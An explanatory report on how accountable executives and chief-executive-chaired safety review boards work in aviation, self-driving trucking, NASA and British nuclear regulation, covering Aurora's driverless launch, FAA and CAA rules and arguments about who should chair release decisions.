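# Safety review boards chaired by chief executives and the accountable executive in safety-critical technology companies

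## What are an accountable executive and a safety review board?

In aviation, and in some newer industries where a faulty product can kill people, companies name one person who answers for safety. This accountable executive, usually the chief executive, controls the money and staff that safety depends on. A safety review board, a committee of senior managers, supports that person by reviewing the company's main safety risks. The hardest test of this arrangement is a release decision, when the company decides whether to put a product, or a new version of it, into use outside testing.

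Aurora Innovation, a US developer of self-driving trucks, made such a decision in spring 2025. Until then its trucks had carried a trained operator who could take the wheel. At the start of May, Aurora (2025) announced that it was making regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston with no driver and had already covered more than 1,200 miles that way. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before the launch, its Safety Review Board collectively makes the launch decision and gives the final sign-off. The board's members head functions such as software, hardware and operations. Ultimate accountability for safety, however, rests with the chief executive, Chris Urmson, as accountable executive. If the board decided to launch and Urmson disagreed, he would be accountable for the group's decision.

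### How a company comes to accept a risk

The accountable executive and the safety review board are both part of a safety management system, a company's organised way of managing safety risks. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flight, divides the system into four parts in *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025). Safety policy sets the goals, commits the resources and establishes who is accountable. In safety risk management, staff look for hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide what to do about it. Safety assurance means monitoring whether the safeguards work in practice. Aurora, for instance, tracks how often its trucks brake hard. A single hard stop may have prevented a crash, but a rising rate prompts an investigation. Safety promotion is training and communication,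 which help people who notice a problem know how to report it.

These four activities are ongoing. For a particular release, a company may also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as that a truck is acceptably safe to drive itself between Dallas and Houston. Engineers break that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as test results.

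A safety case has to change when the vehicle or its use changes. While a human sat in the cab, Aurora's safety case had to cover how the company hired and trained its operators and whether they could control the vehicle. Those claims don't apply to driverless trips, where the truck itself has to handle a burst tyre by detecting the damage, checking the rest of the system and pulling over when it safely can. Before launching a different truck with new hardware in July 2026, Aurora closed a safety case covering both the truck and the hardware, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Aurora scales driverless operations with new International LT Series trucks*.

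"Closing" a safety case means settling all its claims, and companies sometimes report how far along they are. Kodiak AI, another self-driving truck developer, put its driverless long-haul safety case at 93% complete in September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), and still planned to start commercial operations by the end of the year. The percentage measures progress through the argument and doesn't show how much danger the remaining 7% involves.

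Settling a claim does not always mean proving it. When a requirement fails its test at Aurora, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk, or ask the Safety Review Board to accept it. The risk that remains after safeguards is called residual risk, and agreeing to operate with it is called risk acceptance. Aurora's board also reviews the outstanding risks together at regular meetings. This is sensible, since ten risks that each look tolerable may be intolerable in combination. More testing can reduce the residual risk, but someone must still decide whether to accept what remains. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) defines safety as a state in which people have reduced and controlled risks "to an acceptable level", which requires someone to decide what level is acceptable.

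### The accountable executive

In the manual, ICAO describes the accountable executive as a "single, identifiable person" responsible for the performance of the safety management system. European aviation rules call the equivalent role the accountable manager. The role belongs to one person because, if several executives shared it, each could blame the others after an accident. Control of resources matters just as much. A safety director who has to ask someone else for a budget cannot easily answer for the result, because whoever refuses the money has in effect made the safety decision.

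The accountable executive has final authority to resolve safety issues and stop an operation, but does not have to run the safety system day to day. ICAO allows managers to delegate responsibility but not accountability. A chief executive in this role may therefore assign the collection of hazard reports to a safety manager (often a chief safety officer in larger companies) but remains accountable for whether anyone acts on them.

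ICAO's guidance is less consistent on how far an accountable executive can delegate decisions. One paragraph of the manual rules out delegating decisions about safety risks, but a few paragraphs later the manual lets a company assign decisions on tolerable risk to a manager or a committee, provided that anything above a set level goes to someone more senior. The most workable reading is that the accountable executive sets the limits, lets others decide within them, and remains answerable for all the decisions. ICAO's current standards support this reading, since they require a company to define which levels of management may decide that a risk is tolerable. National and European laws add their own criteria for the role.

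### The safety review board and its neighbours

ICAO uses "safety review board" for a company's highest-level safety committee. The accountable executive and senior managers sit on it, and the safety manager attends as an adviser. The board considers strategic questions of safety policy, resource allocation, and whether the company is meeting its own safety objectives. ICAO's manual does not list product launches among the board's tasks, and it assigns the assessment of new technology's safety effects to a more junior group. Aurora's board has a more specific job than the one in the manual, because its members approve or reject a particular launch.

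ICAO's standards require a company to identify an accountable executive, but their framework for a safety management system does not mention a safety review board. The board comes from guidance, which leaves companies considerable freedom over its membership and powers.

Several other bodies have confusingly similar names.

| Body | Who sits on it | Where it stands | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
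| Safety review board | The accountable executive and senior managers | Top of management | Reviews the main safety risks and resources; at some companies, decides on release |
| Board safety committee | Company directors | Above management | Oversees the chief executive and other managers on safety |
| Outside advisory panel | Experts from outside the company | Outside the chain of command | Offers opinions and criticism |
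| Safety action group | Managers and front-line staff | Below the safety review board | Puts the board's strategy into practice and deals with specific hazards |

A safety review board is made up of managers and is easily confused with the board of directors. Directors can normally replace a chief executive, but the managers on a safety review board usually work for the chief executive, so they would be voting against the person who sets their pay. A safety committee of the board of directors does not have that problem, though its members spend far less time inside the company and depend on managers for much of what they know.

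Aurora also set up an outside panel, the Safety Advisory Board, in 2021. Its members include a former head of the US road safety regulator and a former Boeing chief pilot for flight operations safety. They meet with Aurora monthly and advise on its general approach to safety, while the Safety Review Board decides whether to launch.

### Advising, deciding, overruling and checking

Titles are a poor guide to what a person or committee can do. An adviser gives an opinion that someone else may reject. ICAO's safety manager has this role at the safety review board, however expert or senior. A decision-maker settles the matter in the ordinary course of business, by approving or refusing a launch or by accepting a residual risk.

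Overruling means reversing someone else's decision. The accountable executive can overrule subordinates, and a board of directors can overrule the accountable executive. Checking means examining the evidence and reporting whether the company did what it was supposed to do. It doesn't include the power to halt anything unless someone adds that power. In 2024 Aurora hired the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety management system. Over two months the auditors read documents and interviewed the chief executive, safety leaders and a random selection of employees, and they concluded that the system went beyond industry guidance. This is decent evidence that the system existed in practice as well as on paper. But Aurora commissioned the audit, and the auditors finished months before anyone decided to operate without a driver.

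One office can hold several of these powers. An aviation regulator both checks and overrules, because ICAO's standards require an aircraft manufacturer's safety management system to be acceptable to the state where the company builds its aircraft. A chief executive who chairs a safety review board takes part in its decisions and may also be able to overrule them. The chief executive cannot check those decisions independently, so someone else has to.

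Influence can also come from outside the formal structure. Paccar made Aurora's trucks but had no seat on its Safety Review Board. A couple of weeks after Aurora's launch, Paccar asked for a human observer to return to the cab, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

### From airlines to self-driving trucks

ICAO's first safety management standards have applied since November 2001, according to its *SARPs Standards and Recommended Practices*. In March 2006, ICAO set a standard that governments must require airlines to have safety management systems, and it published the first edition of its safety manual that year. The sample company structure in that edition had no safety review board. The second edition introduced the board and the safety action group. It was still a draft when a European working group of industry and regulators reviewed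 it for ECAST's *Organisational Structures* (2008).

By then, accountable managers were common in European airlines. The working group sent airlines a questionnaire and got nine replies. Seven of the nine had a single senior manager with ultimate accountability for safety, and at six of those it was the accountable manager. Only two airlines mentioned formal meetings between that person and the safety department, and the working group judged that none had a fully working risk management programme. ECAST acknowledged that nine airlines are too few to represent the industry, but the replies suggest that appointing someone was easier than setting up the processes to support the role. European regulators were already proposing, in draft guidance, that any organisation with more than 20 people have a safety manager, a safety action group, and a safety review board chaired by the accountable manager.

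ICAO gathered its scattered provisions into a single safety management annex in 2013. In the United States, Congress ordered a rule for airlines in 2010, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issued it in 2015. *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) required each airline to designate an accountable executive and have a full safety management system running within three years. The FAA was less strict about committees. It noted that most large airlines already had a corporate committee that included their most senior managers, while a small airline might convene one when needed. A third of the 90 airlines covered by the rule had ten aircraft or fewer.

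The FAA based its case on 123 accidents over ten years. It judged that a safety management system could have helped address their causes. Its economic estimate was less decisive, with costs of $135 million in present value over ten years and benefits of between $105 million and $242 million. The cost figure excluded what airlines would spend fixing the problems they found. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to companies that design and build aircraft.

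Self-driving companies adopted the model without waiting for such a rule. Aurora says it based its system on long-standing aerospace guidance and adapted it to autonomous vehicles. Beuse, testifying to Congress for the company, described the chief executive as the accountable executive and the Safety Review Board as the place for decisions on safety risk. In its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026), the self-driving car developer Motional also describes a Safety Review Board of leaders from across the company, who oversee safety in operations, product design and cybersecurity.

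Developers of advanced AI have partly similar arrangements under other names. Several publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they test their strongest models for severe risks and what must be in place before release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safety evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, so it has a power to advise. The similarity to aviation does not establish a common origin, because any company facing a risky yes-or-no decision may independently decide to have senior people review the evidence together.

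## What makes someone the accountable executive in law?

National law settles who qualifies as a company's accountable executive. In the United States the definition is in section 5.25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which contains the federal aviation rules. Under eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), the government's online copy of those rules, a company must identify one person who passes four tests:

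1. The person is the final authority over the operations that the company's certificate allows.
2. The person controls the financial resources those operations require.
3. The person controls the human resources those operations require.
4. The person retains ultimate responsibility for the safety performance of those operations.

A certificate here is the FAA's permission for an activity such as running an airline or building an aircraft. According to the FAA's guidance for operators, *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), the accountable executive may hold other jobs, and their job title doesn't matter. A candidate must pass all four tests. If they fail any, the FAA advises the company to start again with someone else.

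### Which companies must name one

Until 2024 this rule applied only to airlines. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended it to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and most makers of whole aircraft, engines or propellers. Congress had ordered the change for manufacturers in 2020. The FAA also drew on recommendations from US accident investigators and from an international review of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control system.

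| Company | What it must do, and by when |
|---|---|
| Existing airlines | Revise their safety management systems by 28 May 2025 |
| Existing charter, commuter and air tour operators | Have a working system, and declare this to the FAA, by 28 May 2027 |
| Existing manufacturers with approval for both the design and the production of the same product | Submit a plan by 28 November 2024 and have a working system by 28 May 2027 |
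| Manufacturers now applying for production approval | Submit a plan during the approval process and have a working system within 36 months of submitting it |

The manufacturers' deadlines also apply to companies that build someone else's design under licence, and companies that license out their own designs have similar deadlines. At the end of 2026, airlines must already comply, while charter operators and established manufacturers have just under five months left.

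The extension leaves out much of the industry. According to the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *Safety Management Systems for Part 21 Type and Production Certificate Holders* (2024), a company does not have to comply if it makes only parts or holds approval only for modifying an existing design.

The amendment hardly changed the tests. LegalFix's *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel*, a copy of section 5.25 from before the amendment, contains the same four. The older text required a "certificate holder" to name an executive, while the current text uses "person", a legal term that includes companies as well as individuals.

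### The four tests

The accountable executive's final authority covers only operations under the certificate. The head of an airline that also owns hotels could qualify without having authority over the hotels. The executive's authority is also final only within the company, because a safety management system does not replace the FAA approvals a manufacturer already needs. The executive can hold back an aircraft that the FAA would allow to fly, but still needs the FAA's approval to release one.

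A candidate must control both money and staff, so a factory head with a generous budget still fails if head office decides how many inspectors the factory may hire. A sensible reading of "controls" is that the person can direct the money and people that the certified operations need without asking another manager. This reading fits the FAA's position, in its guidance for operators, that technical managers cannot keep their processes reliable unless executives give them enough people and money. "Controls" cannot mean unlimited control, since directors can cut any chief executive's budget.

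An inspector can find out who approves budgets and hiring, but ultimate responsibility is something a company assigns. Under the rule, the executive "retains" this responsibility even after delegating the work. US public transport has a narrower version of the role. Under the Federal Transit Administration rule *49 CFR part 673 Changes (April 2024)* (2024), a transit agency's accountable executive has ultimate responsibility for carrying out the agency's safety plan. An airline's accountable executive is responsible for the safety performance itself, and would have to answer for poor results even after completing every item in a plan.

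A single person must meet all four tests. Companies tried to loosen this requirement before the FAA issued the first version of the rule in 2015. Bombardier, an aircraft manufacturer, objected that the proposal did not let companies divide the tasks among several executives. Three airline associations wanted the safety management representative, a more junior manager, to be responsible for implementing the system. The FAA refused because it wanted top management to be closely involved in overseeing safety. It did let companies appoint several safety managers below the executive, where it had first proposed one representative.

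### What the executive must do, and what others can do

Section 5.25 gives the accountable executive five duties. The executive must make sure that the safety management system works across the company, develop and sign the safety policy, communicate it to staff, and review it regularly. The executive must also regularly review the company's safety performance and direct any action needed to correct substandard performance. The FAA does not define "regularly", but it expects operators to keep records of the reviews.

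The accountable executive signs the safety policy, which must include a clear statement about providing the resources that the safety management system needs. The person who controls the money therefore commits in writing to providing them. The policy must also set measurable objectives. In its guidance for manufacturers, the FAA rejects a promise to maintain a zero-accident rate as a slogan, and suggests tracking measures such as the time taken to investigate employees' hazard reports.

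The executive can delegate most of the daily work. Section 5.25 requires the executive to appoint enough managers to coordinate the system, help identify hazards and analyse risks, monitor whether safeguards are working, promote safety, and report back regularly. Staff can help draft the safety policy, but the accountable executive must sign it. The FAA's instructions to its staff (2026) allow another senior manager to sign the declaration of compliance, in which a charter or air tour operator confirms that it has a working system.

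The executive cannot delegate the role itself, the reviews, or ultimate responsibility for the results. An executive who has delegated the work depends on other people's reports to know how it is going. According to the FAA's guidance for operators, by the time information about maintenance reaches a chief executive, it may show little more than whether the work met a financial target. An executive who saw only that would learn almost nothing about safety. Partly for this reason, the FAA wants the designated safety managers to have direct access to the accountable executive and enough independence to recommend improvements.

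### Who may accept a risk

Section 5.23 separately requires the company to define in its safety policy the safety accountability of the accountable executive, managers and employees. The company must also identify which levels of management may decide to accept a safety risk.

The FAA's guidance for manufacturers includes a sample arrangement in which the company rates each risk as high, medium or low. The manager who runs the process concerned may accept a low risk. A medium risk goes to a department manager or a safety committee, and a high risk goes to the accountable executive. At an airline, the manager of the battery shop or of cargo handling, who knows the work best, might accept a low risk.

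This is only an example, and section 5.23 does not specify which risks must go to the top. A company that rated very few risks as high would seldom send one to its accountable executive. The FAA can look into this when it evaluates the system, but the company sets its own ratings and cut-off points. Anyone judging such an arrangement should therefore look at how the company rates its risks as well as who signs for them.

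The sample assigns the highest risks to one person and medium risks to a committee, whereas Aurora's Safety Review Board makes the launch decision, even if the chief executive disagrees. Aurora can do this because the FAA's rule does not apply to trucks. An airline that let a committee overrule its accountable executive on whether to start an operation would have trouble showing that the executive was the final authority.

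### Who owes the duties

Under the US rule, the company must identify the accountable executive, define everyone's accountability and decide who may accept risks. The rule names the accountable executive as the person who must sign the policy, carry out the reviews, correct poor performance and appoint safety managers.

No section in part 5 of the aviation rules, which includes 5.23 and 5.25, sets a fine or a ban for an executive who neglects these duties, or a separate penalty for the company. Any punishment would have to come from other law. The phrase "ultimate responsibility" in section 5.25 establishes whose job safety is, which is useful to an investigator or a regulator, but an executive cannot determine from the phrase alone what they personally stand to lose.

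When one pilot is the whole business, as at some of the smallest companies, the division does not exist. The FAA exempts such pilots from several requirements, including the duty to communicate the safety policy throughout the organisation, but they must still act as their own accountable executive.

### The European accountable manager

The European accountable manager has much the same job. FOCA's *Certification Leaflet Management System* (2017), guidance on the European rules from Switzerland's aviation regulator, describes someone with overall responsibility for running the organisation and direct accountability for safety. The accountable manager must have the authority to ensure that the organisation can finance all its activities and carry them out to the required standard. They also endorse the safety policy and a statement that the organisation will keep complying with the rules.

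Under the US rule the company identifies its own accountable executive, but in Switzerland the regulator must approve the nomination beforehand and also approve how the organisation defines the manager's accountability. This gives the regulator a chance to reject a figurehead before anything goes wrong.

The Swiss guidance also covers an accountable manager who is not the chief executive. The regulator should be satisfied that this person has direct access to the chief executive and has the funding that air operations need. This looks somewhat easier to meet than the American test, since money allocated from above is enough. The arrangement is also more fragile, because a chief executive who can cut the allocation mid-year still holds much of the power that the accountable manager is supposed to have.

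European organisations must also have a compliance monitoring manager, who checks that they follow the rules. The accountable manager appoints this person, who must have direct access to the accountable manager. The compliance monitoring manager cannot also manage an area such as flight operations or crew training, so nobody audits their own department. This arrangement gives less protection against the accountable manager, who chooses the person doing the checking. In simpler organisations the accountable manager may even take on the compliance role, if someone independent carries out the audits.

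US law also has an "accountable manager", whose job differs from the accountable executive's. Section 21.135 of the aviation rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires an aircraft manufacturer to name an accountable manager who has authority over all production operations and serves as the main contact with the FAA. The rule does not require this person to control the company's money or its design work, so a factory director could be the accountable manager for production while the chief executive is the accountable executive for safety.

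### A worked example

Suppose an industrial group makes farm machinery and light aircraft. Its aircraft division is a separate company that holds the certificates for designing and building the aircraft. The division head has an annual budget of $300 million, hires and dismisses staff, and can stop and restart production. The group's chief executive agrees the budget once a year and otherwise leaves the division alone. A chief safety officer runs a department of 40 people and can recommend stopping production.

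| Test | Group chief executive | Division head | Chief safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final authority over designing and building the aircraft | No, leaves this to the division head | Yes | No, can only recommend |
| Controls the money | Sets the yearly total but does not direct the spending | Yes | Only for the safety department |
| Controls the staff | Appoints only the division head | Yes | Only for the safety department |
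| Retains ultimate responsibility for safety performance | No | Yes, the company has assigned it here | No |

The division head is the best candidate for accountable executive because they settle matters in the ordinary running of the division. The group chief executive's power to dismiss the division head does not rule this out, since a board of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive too, and by that reasoning hardly any chief executive could be an accountable executive.

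Controlling a budget is not enough to make someone the accountable executive. Suppose the group now requires its chief executive's consent for any production stoppage longer than a day, and freezes hiring in every division. The division head still has the $300 million but is no longer the final authority and no longer controls the staff. The group chief executive has taken over both powers, already sets the budget, and is now the natural choice. The company would still have to give the group chief executive control of the division's spending and ultimate responsibility for its safety.

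The chief safety officer does not qualify as accountable executive in either version, and more power over safety would not necessarily change that. The group could let the safety officer stop production without asking anyone, which would be a valuable check, but the officer still could not hire more inspectors for the factory or pay for a redesign. To pass the tests, the officer would need control of the division's whole budget and workforce. They would then be running the division, with no separate safety officer to advise them. The FAA's guidance for operators treats designated safety managers as advisers and does not expect them to accept risks in other managers' areas, where they may not be the best qualified. The usual exception is a small charter company, whose owner may also act as safety manager. Even there, the owner qualifies as accountable executive because they own and run the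 business.

Real corporate structures can be more complicated than this. The FAA publishes flowcharts to help companies choose the accountable executive, but it acknowledges that they cannot cover every structure and asks operators to take unclear cases to its local offices.

Suppose finally that the group buys a charter airline, which has its own certificate. Each business could keep its own accountable executive. They could also share a corporate safety management system, which the FAA (2025) describes as a set of standard processes used by both a parent organisation and its satellites. *Flight Standards Service and Aircraft Certification Acknowledgement* (2026), a notice from the US aviation trade association NATA, says that in March 2026 the FAA introduced a voluntary framework for groups with several certificates, built around a single accountable executive. To fill that role, the head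 of the aircraft division would also need control of the airline's pilots and money. The group chief executive probably could fill it, but would have to take back some control from the division heads.

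## How does a safety review board work, and why does the chief executive chair it?

The safety review board exists to give a company's accountable executive a regular way to learn about the main risks and to make other managers deal with them. The US rules let airlines arrange their own committees, but British and European guidance specifies who sits on the board and who chairs it.

### Who sits on the board and what they do

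Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), publishes guidance that developed from the European proposals of 2008. The guidance sets out "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods the CAA has agreed in advance to accept for meeting a rule. A company can propose another method, but has to persuade the CAA that it works.

For larger and more complex airlines, the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system* recommends that the accountable manager chair the safety review board. The other members are the heads of functional areas, such as flight operations. The board monitors the airline's safety performance against its own policy and objectives, whether managers take safety actions on time, and whether the safety management processes work. It should also ensure that the airline allocates enough resources to meet its own safety targets.

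The guidance for maintenance firms is almost the same. Under the CAA's *AMC1 145.A.200(a)(1) Management system*, the accountable manager again chairs the board and sits with the managers the firm has nominated under the maintenance rules. The board may also review the results of compliance monitoring. A small or simple firm can do without a board if it carries out a risk assessment and the regulator agrees. The safety manager then takes over the board's tasks, and may have to ensure that the firm has adequate resources without having control over them.

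Manufacturers have more latitude over who chairs the board and who sits on it. Under the CAA's *AMC1 21.A.139(a) Production management system*, the accountable manager "normally" chairs the board, its members are "generally" the nominated managers, and the company can adapt the membership to its needs. A manufacturer with a good reason could therefore have its chief operating officer chair the board and still follow the guidance.

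The safety manager runs the system from day to day and starts internal investigations, but the CAA's airline guidance provides only that the manager "may attend, as appropriate". ICAO's manual, by contrast, gives the safety manager a place at the meetings as an adviser.

The safety action groups, which put the board's strategy into practice, need to meet more often than the board. In ECAST's hypothetical airline with about 40,000 employees, the chief executive chairs quarterly meetings of the safety review board, and the safety action groups meet monthly.

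A committee that meets four times a year cannot approve every release. An aircraft factory may deliver several aircraft between meetings, and the CAA does not list approving them among the board's tasks. ICAO allows a committee to approve changes, so a company can require its safety review board to approve releases, as Aurora did, but the company has to give the board that power itself.

### One hazard, from first report to later check

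Suppose an airline flies a short route where aircraft often meet turbulence during descent. (The airline and its figures are illustrative.) A flight attendant reports falling while clearing away hot drinks shortly before landing. The safety manager's staff search older reports and find five similar falls in two years, one of which broke a colleague's ankle.

The first step is to describe the hazard properly. ICAO warns that people often confuse a hazard with its consequences. If a crew member breaks an ankle in turbulence, the hazard is that the crew are on their feet with hot drinks during a rough part of the flight, and the broken ankle is a consequence. An airline that treated the injury as the hazard might buy better first-aid kits rather than prevent the next injury.

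The staff then rate the risk on two scales. ICAO's example scales are below, and any likelihood can go with any severity.

| Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|
| 5 Frequent: likely to occur many times | A Catastrophic: multiple deaths or the loss of the aircraft |
| 4 Occasional: likely to occur sometimes | B Hazardous: serious injury, major damage or a large reduction in safety margins |
| 3 Remote: unlikely, but possible | C Major: injury, a serious incident or a significant reduction in safety margins |
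| 2 Improbable: very unlikely | D Minor: a minor incident, operating limits or use of emergency procedures |
| 1 Extremely improbable: almost inconceivable | E Negligible: few consequences |

The staff judge that another serious injury is likely to occur sometimes, which makes the risk 4B. ICAO uses 4B as a worked example and places it in the intolerable range, where a company must reduce the risk or stop the activity. The head of cabin services therefore suspends hot drinks on the route that week. Waiting for the next quarterly board meeting could leave the risk in place for up to three months.

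A safety action group of cabin crew, pilots and schedulers looks for a permanent solution and finds the same problem on 20 short routes. Ending hot drinks on all of them would cost $2 million a year in sales. Finishing the service ten minutes earlier would cost $300,000, and the group expects this to make a serious injury remote, lowering the risk to 3B. The airline treats 3B as tolerable and normally lets a department head accept it. But this choice affects sales and rosters across the network, so the group sends it to the safety review board.

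At the board meeting, the commercial director favours the cheaper option, and the safety manager points out that it relies on crews keeping to a timetable. The chief executive chooses the earlier finish and accepts the residual risk. The minutes list the head of cabin services as the owner of the change, with a deadline of 60 days. The safety manager will check the results after six months.

The check shows that on 30% of flights the crew are still clearing drinks in the last ten minutes, because late departures leave less time for the service. ICAO's manual calls this "practical drift", a term from Scott Snook's theory of how daily work departs from the way its designers planned it. The likelihood is back at 4, and the board has to decide again, knowing that the cheaper option did not work.

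The matrix helps managers compare unlike risks, but its ratings are judgements. ICAO describes an occasional event as one that "has occurred infrequently" and a remote event as one that "has occurred rarely". Five falls in two years could fit either description. If the staff had chosen "remote" at the start, the head of cabin services could have accepted the risk alone, and the board might never have discussed it.

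### The case for a chief executive in the chair

ICAO recommends that accountable executives lead regular safety meetings, mainly because a chief executive can move money and people between departments during the meeting. If a safety director had chaired the meeting in the example, they could have recommended giving up $2 million in sales, but the commercial director could have appealed to the chief executive afterwards. The chief executive would then have made the real decision in a private conversation, probably without the safety manager.

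A chief executive who chairs the board also hears the argument first-hand. A written summary might record the decision to finish cabin service earlier but omit the safety manager's doubt about the timetable. A chief executive who heard that doubt can ask the people who know the work about it, and would find it hard to claim later that nobody mentioned it.

Having the chief executive chair the board leaves little room to argue over who answers for the decision. If a deputy chaired it, the chief executive could treat safety as the deputy's responsibility while still controlling the budget. ICAO adds that staff should see the accountable executive as interested in safety and in charge of it. That benefit is harder to measure, and staff would soon notice if the chief executive attended but never changed anything.

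### The case against

The chief executive also answers for profits. ICAO describes every company as operating between bankruptcy, if it spends too much on protection, and catastrophe, if it spends too little. A chief executive has the authority to strike that balance. But a delay costs money this quarter, while the accident it might prevent may never happen. In ECAST's example of a medium-sized charter airline, the conflict is more personal because the managing director who chairs the board also owns a large share of the business.

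ICAO advises companies to avoid conflicts of interest when they appoint a safety manager. One of its examples is a finance manager who takes the job while having finance duties that compete with safety for funding. A chief executive has at least as strong a financial interest, and this conflict comes with making one person responsible for both safety and the budget.

Another problem is that department heads may defer to the chief executive, who is their boss. They also often run the operations that create the risks under discussion, so a manager who calls a launch unsafe may be admitting to being behind schedule. If the chief executive opens the meeting by saying how much the launch matters, a manager with doubts has to contradict the boss in front of colleagues. The chair can reduce this pressure by asking for objections first and speaking last, but the CAA's guidance does not require it.

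A chief executive can also act only on the warnings that reach them. Suppose each warning must pass through a supervisor, a department manager, a department head and a divisional director, and each of them passes on 80% of the warnings they receive. Only about 41 of every 100 warnings would then reach the chief executive (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

Some of this filtering is useful, because no chief executive can read every report of a torn seat cover. But managers have the most reason to hold back warnings that would delay a project or embarrass their department, so the 41 that arrive may include too few of the serious ones.

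### What a direct reporting line changes

A direct line from the safety manager to the chief executive gives warnings a shorter route. Staff can report hazards to the safety department, and the safety manager can take them to the chief executive. If 80% of warnings get through each of these two steps, 64 of 100 reach the chief executive. If staff send every warning by both this route and the longer one, and the two work independently, about 79 arrive by at least one of them. The routes are probably less independent than this assumes, because both may lose the same warnings when everyone knows that the chief executive is set on a launch date.

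The reporting line also changes the safety manager's position. A safety manager who reports to the head of operations needs that person's help to criticise operations. ICAO once had reservations about bypassing the hierarchy. According to ECAST, the draft second edition of ICAO's manual had safety managers communicate through the committees and kept a "backdoor" to the accountable executive for rare use. By 2018, ICAO wanted a "direct and unequivocal reporting line" for the lead safety manager where several people share the job.

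A direct reporting line may have little effect in practice. Seven of the nine airlines in ECAST's survey had a safety department that reported directly to the accountable manager. One large national carrier said its head of safety worked near the chief executive's office and spoke to the chief executive almost daily. This probably worked well for those two people, but an office move could end the arrangement. ECAST recommended formal, regular and documented communication instead.

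### What research on speaking up adds

Research on the US space agency, NASA, supports the worries about deference and filtering. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, the management scholar Roberto (2026) looks back on a study with Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. They argued that organisations and their leaders sometimes actively play down ambiguous threats, and they examined how NASA's culture and team dynamics made it hard for technical experts to disagree or share bad news. A warning that might mean nothing is easier to play down than a clear danger such as a fuel leak, and many of the warnings before a release are ambiguous in this way.

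Roberto sees many of the same problems in the 2024 test flight of Starliner, a Boeing spacecraft that had thruster trouble while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA set up an independent investigation in February 2025. According to NASA Watch (2026), the investigators found leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns as well as hardware failures. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigators described the leadership as "overly risk-tolerant", although the mission kept the crew safe. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* quotes interviews in which witnesses described yelling in meetings, people berating safety engineers with their microphones muted, and a climate in which dissenting views were ignored.

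Both cases show that experts with relevant knowledge can fail to influence a decision even when they are in the meeting. But both come from one agency, and researchers and investigators examined them because something had gone wrong. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often a chief executive in the chair silences people, or to judge whether another chair would do better.

Having someone else chair the board would not necessarily solve this. The other managers would still know what the chief executive wanted, and the chief executive would hear less of the argument. A chief executive seems the right chair for a committee that allocates resources and makes managers complete the work they promised, which are most of a safety review board's duties under the CAA's guidance. The case is weaker when the committee has to judge whether the evidence for a release is good enough, because that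 judgement depends on expertise, and the people with the most expertise may have the least seniority. A company that uses its safety review board to approve releases therefore needs a stronger check on the chair than the guidance provides.

### NASA's technical authorities

NASA gives some of its experts formal authority that does not depend on the manager whose project they are judging. An interim directive (NASA, 2024), with an expiry date of December 2025, sets up "technical authorities", who are named individuals, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. The Administrator, who heads the agency, delegates power to them through a chain separate from the one that runs projects. Their funding is also separate, and at NASA's regional centres their own part of the organisation signs their performance appraisals.

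When a decision involves residual risk to safety or mission success, the relevant technical authorities must formally agree to it on its technical merits. If the risk is to people or expensive hardware, the responsible safety organisation must also find it acceptable. If human safety is at stake, those who would take the risk, such as astronauts, or their official spokespeople must consent, and the responsible manager must formally accept the risk. By contrast, an aviation safety manager can advise against a risk, but the board can still accept it. The aviation guidance also doesn't require consent from those who would take the risk, and a company probably couldn't ask everyone who shares a road with a driverless truck.

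The project manager remains responsible for the outcome and keeps a good deal of power. The manager must agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority, and so has some influence over who does the checking. If a technical authority disagrees with the manager, the manager may proceed "at risk" while the dispute is resolved, provided this seems best for the project and the next level of management on both sides knows. Each side's superiors try to settle the dispute together, one level at a time. The last appeal is to the Administrator, who is responsible for getting missions flown as well as for their safety, so NASA has moved the conflict between schedule and safety further up the organisation without removing it.

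Other team members can raise a "formal dissent" by writing down their objection and sending it at least two levels above the original decision. If time permits, the two sides prepare a joint paper with the facts they agree on, their competing arguments and their recommendations. Management must document its answer, and the dissenter can appeal up to the Administrator.

NASA already had technical authorities when Starliner flew, and its policy forbade suppressing dissent or retaliating against it. People still described meetings in which safety engineers suffered abuse. A formal right to object lets engineers put their objections on record and take them to more senior people, but they have to be willing to use it, which is hard when their colleagues are shouting.

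### The British nuclear safety committee

Britain's nuclear operators keep the power to decide, but they cannot reject their safety committee's advice in secret. This arrangement comes from Licence Condition 13, a standard condition that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches to nuclear site licences. The ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* reproduces the condition and explains how inspectors should apply it.

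Each operator must have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operation. Five members must be present at every meeting, including an independent one. A member who benefits from the operator in any way beyond the committee fee does not count as independent, which rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Retired staff may serve, but not as the only independent member.

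The operator chooses the members, but ONR can reject any of them. ONR must also approve the committee's terms of reference before the committee can form, and must approve any later changes to them. For Sizewell C, a nuclear power station whose site licence took effect in May 2024, ONR assessed the proposed terms against its inspection guidance and reviewed the proposed members' qualifications and experience (ONR, 2025).

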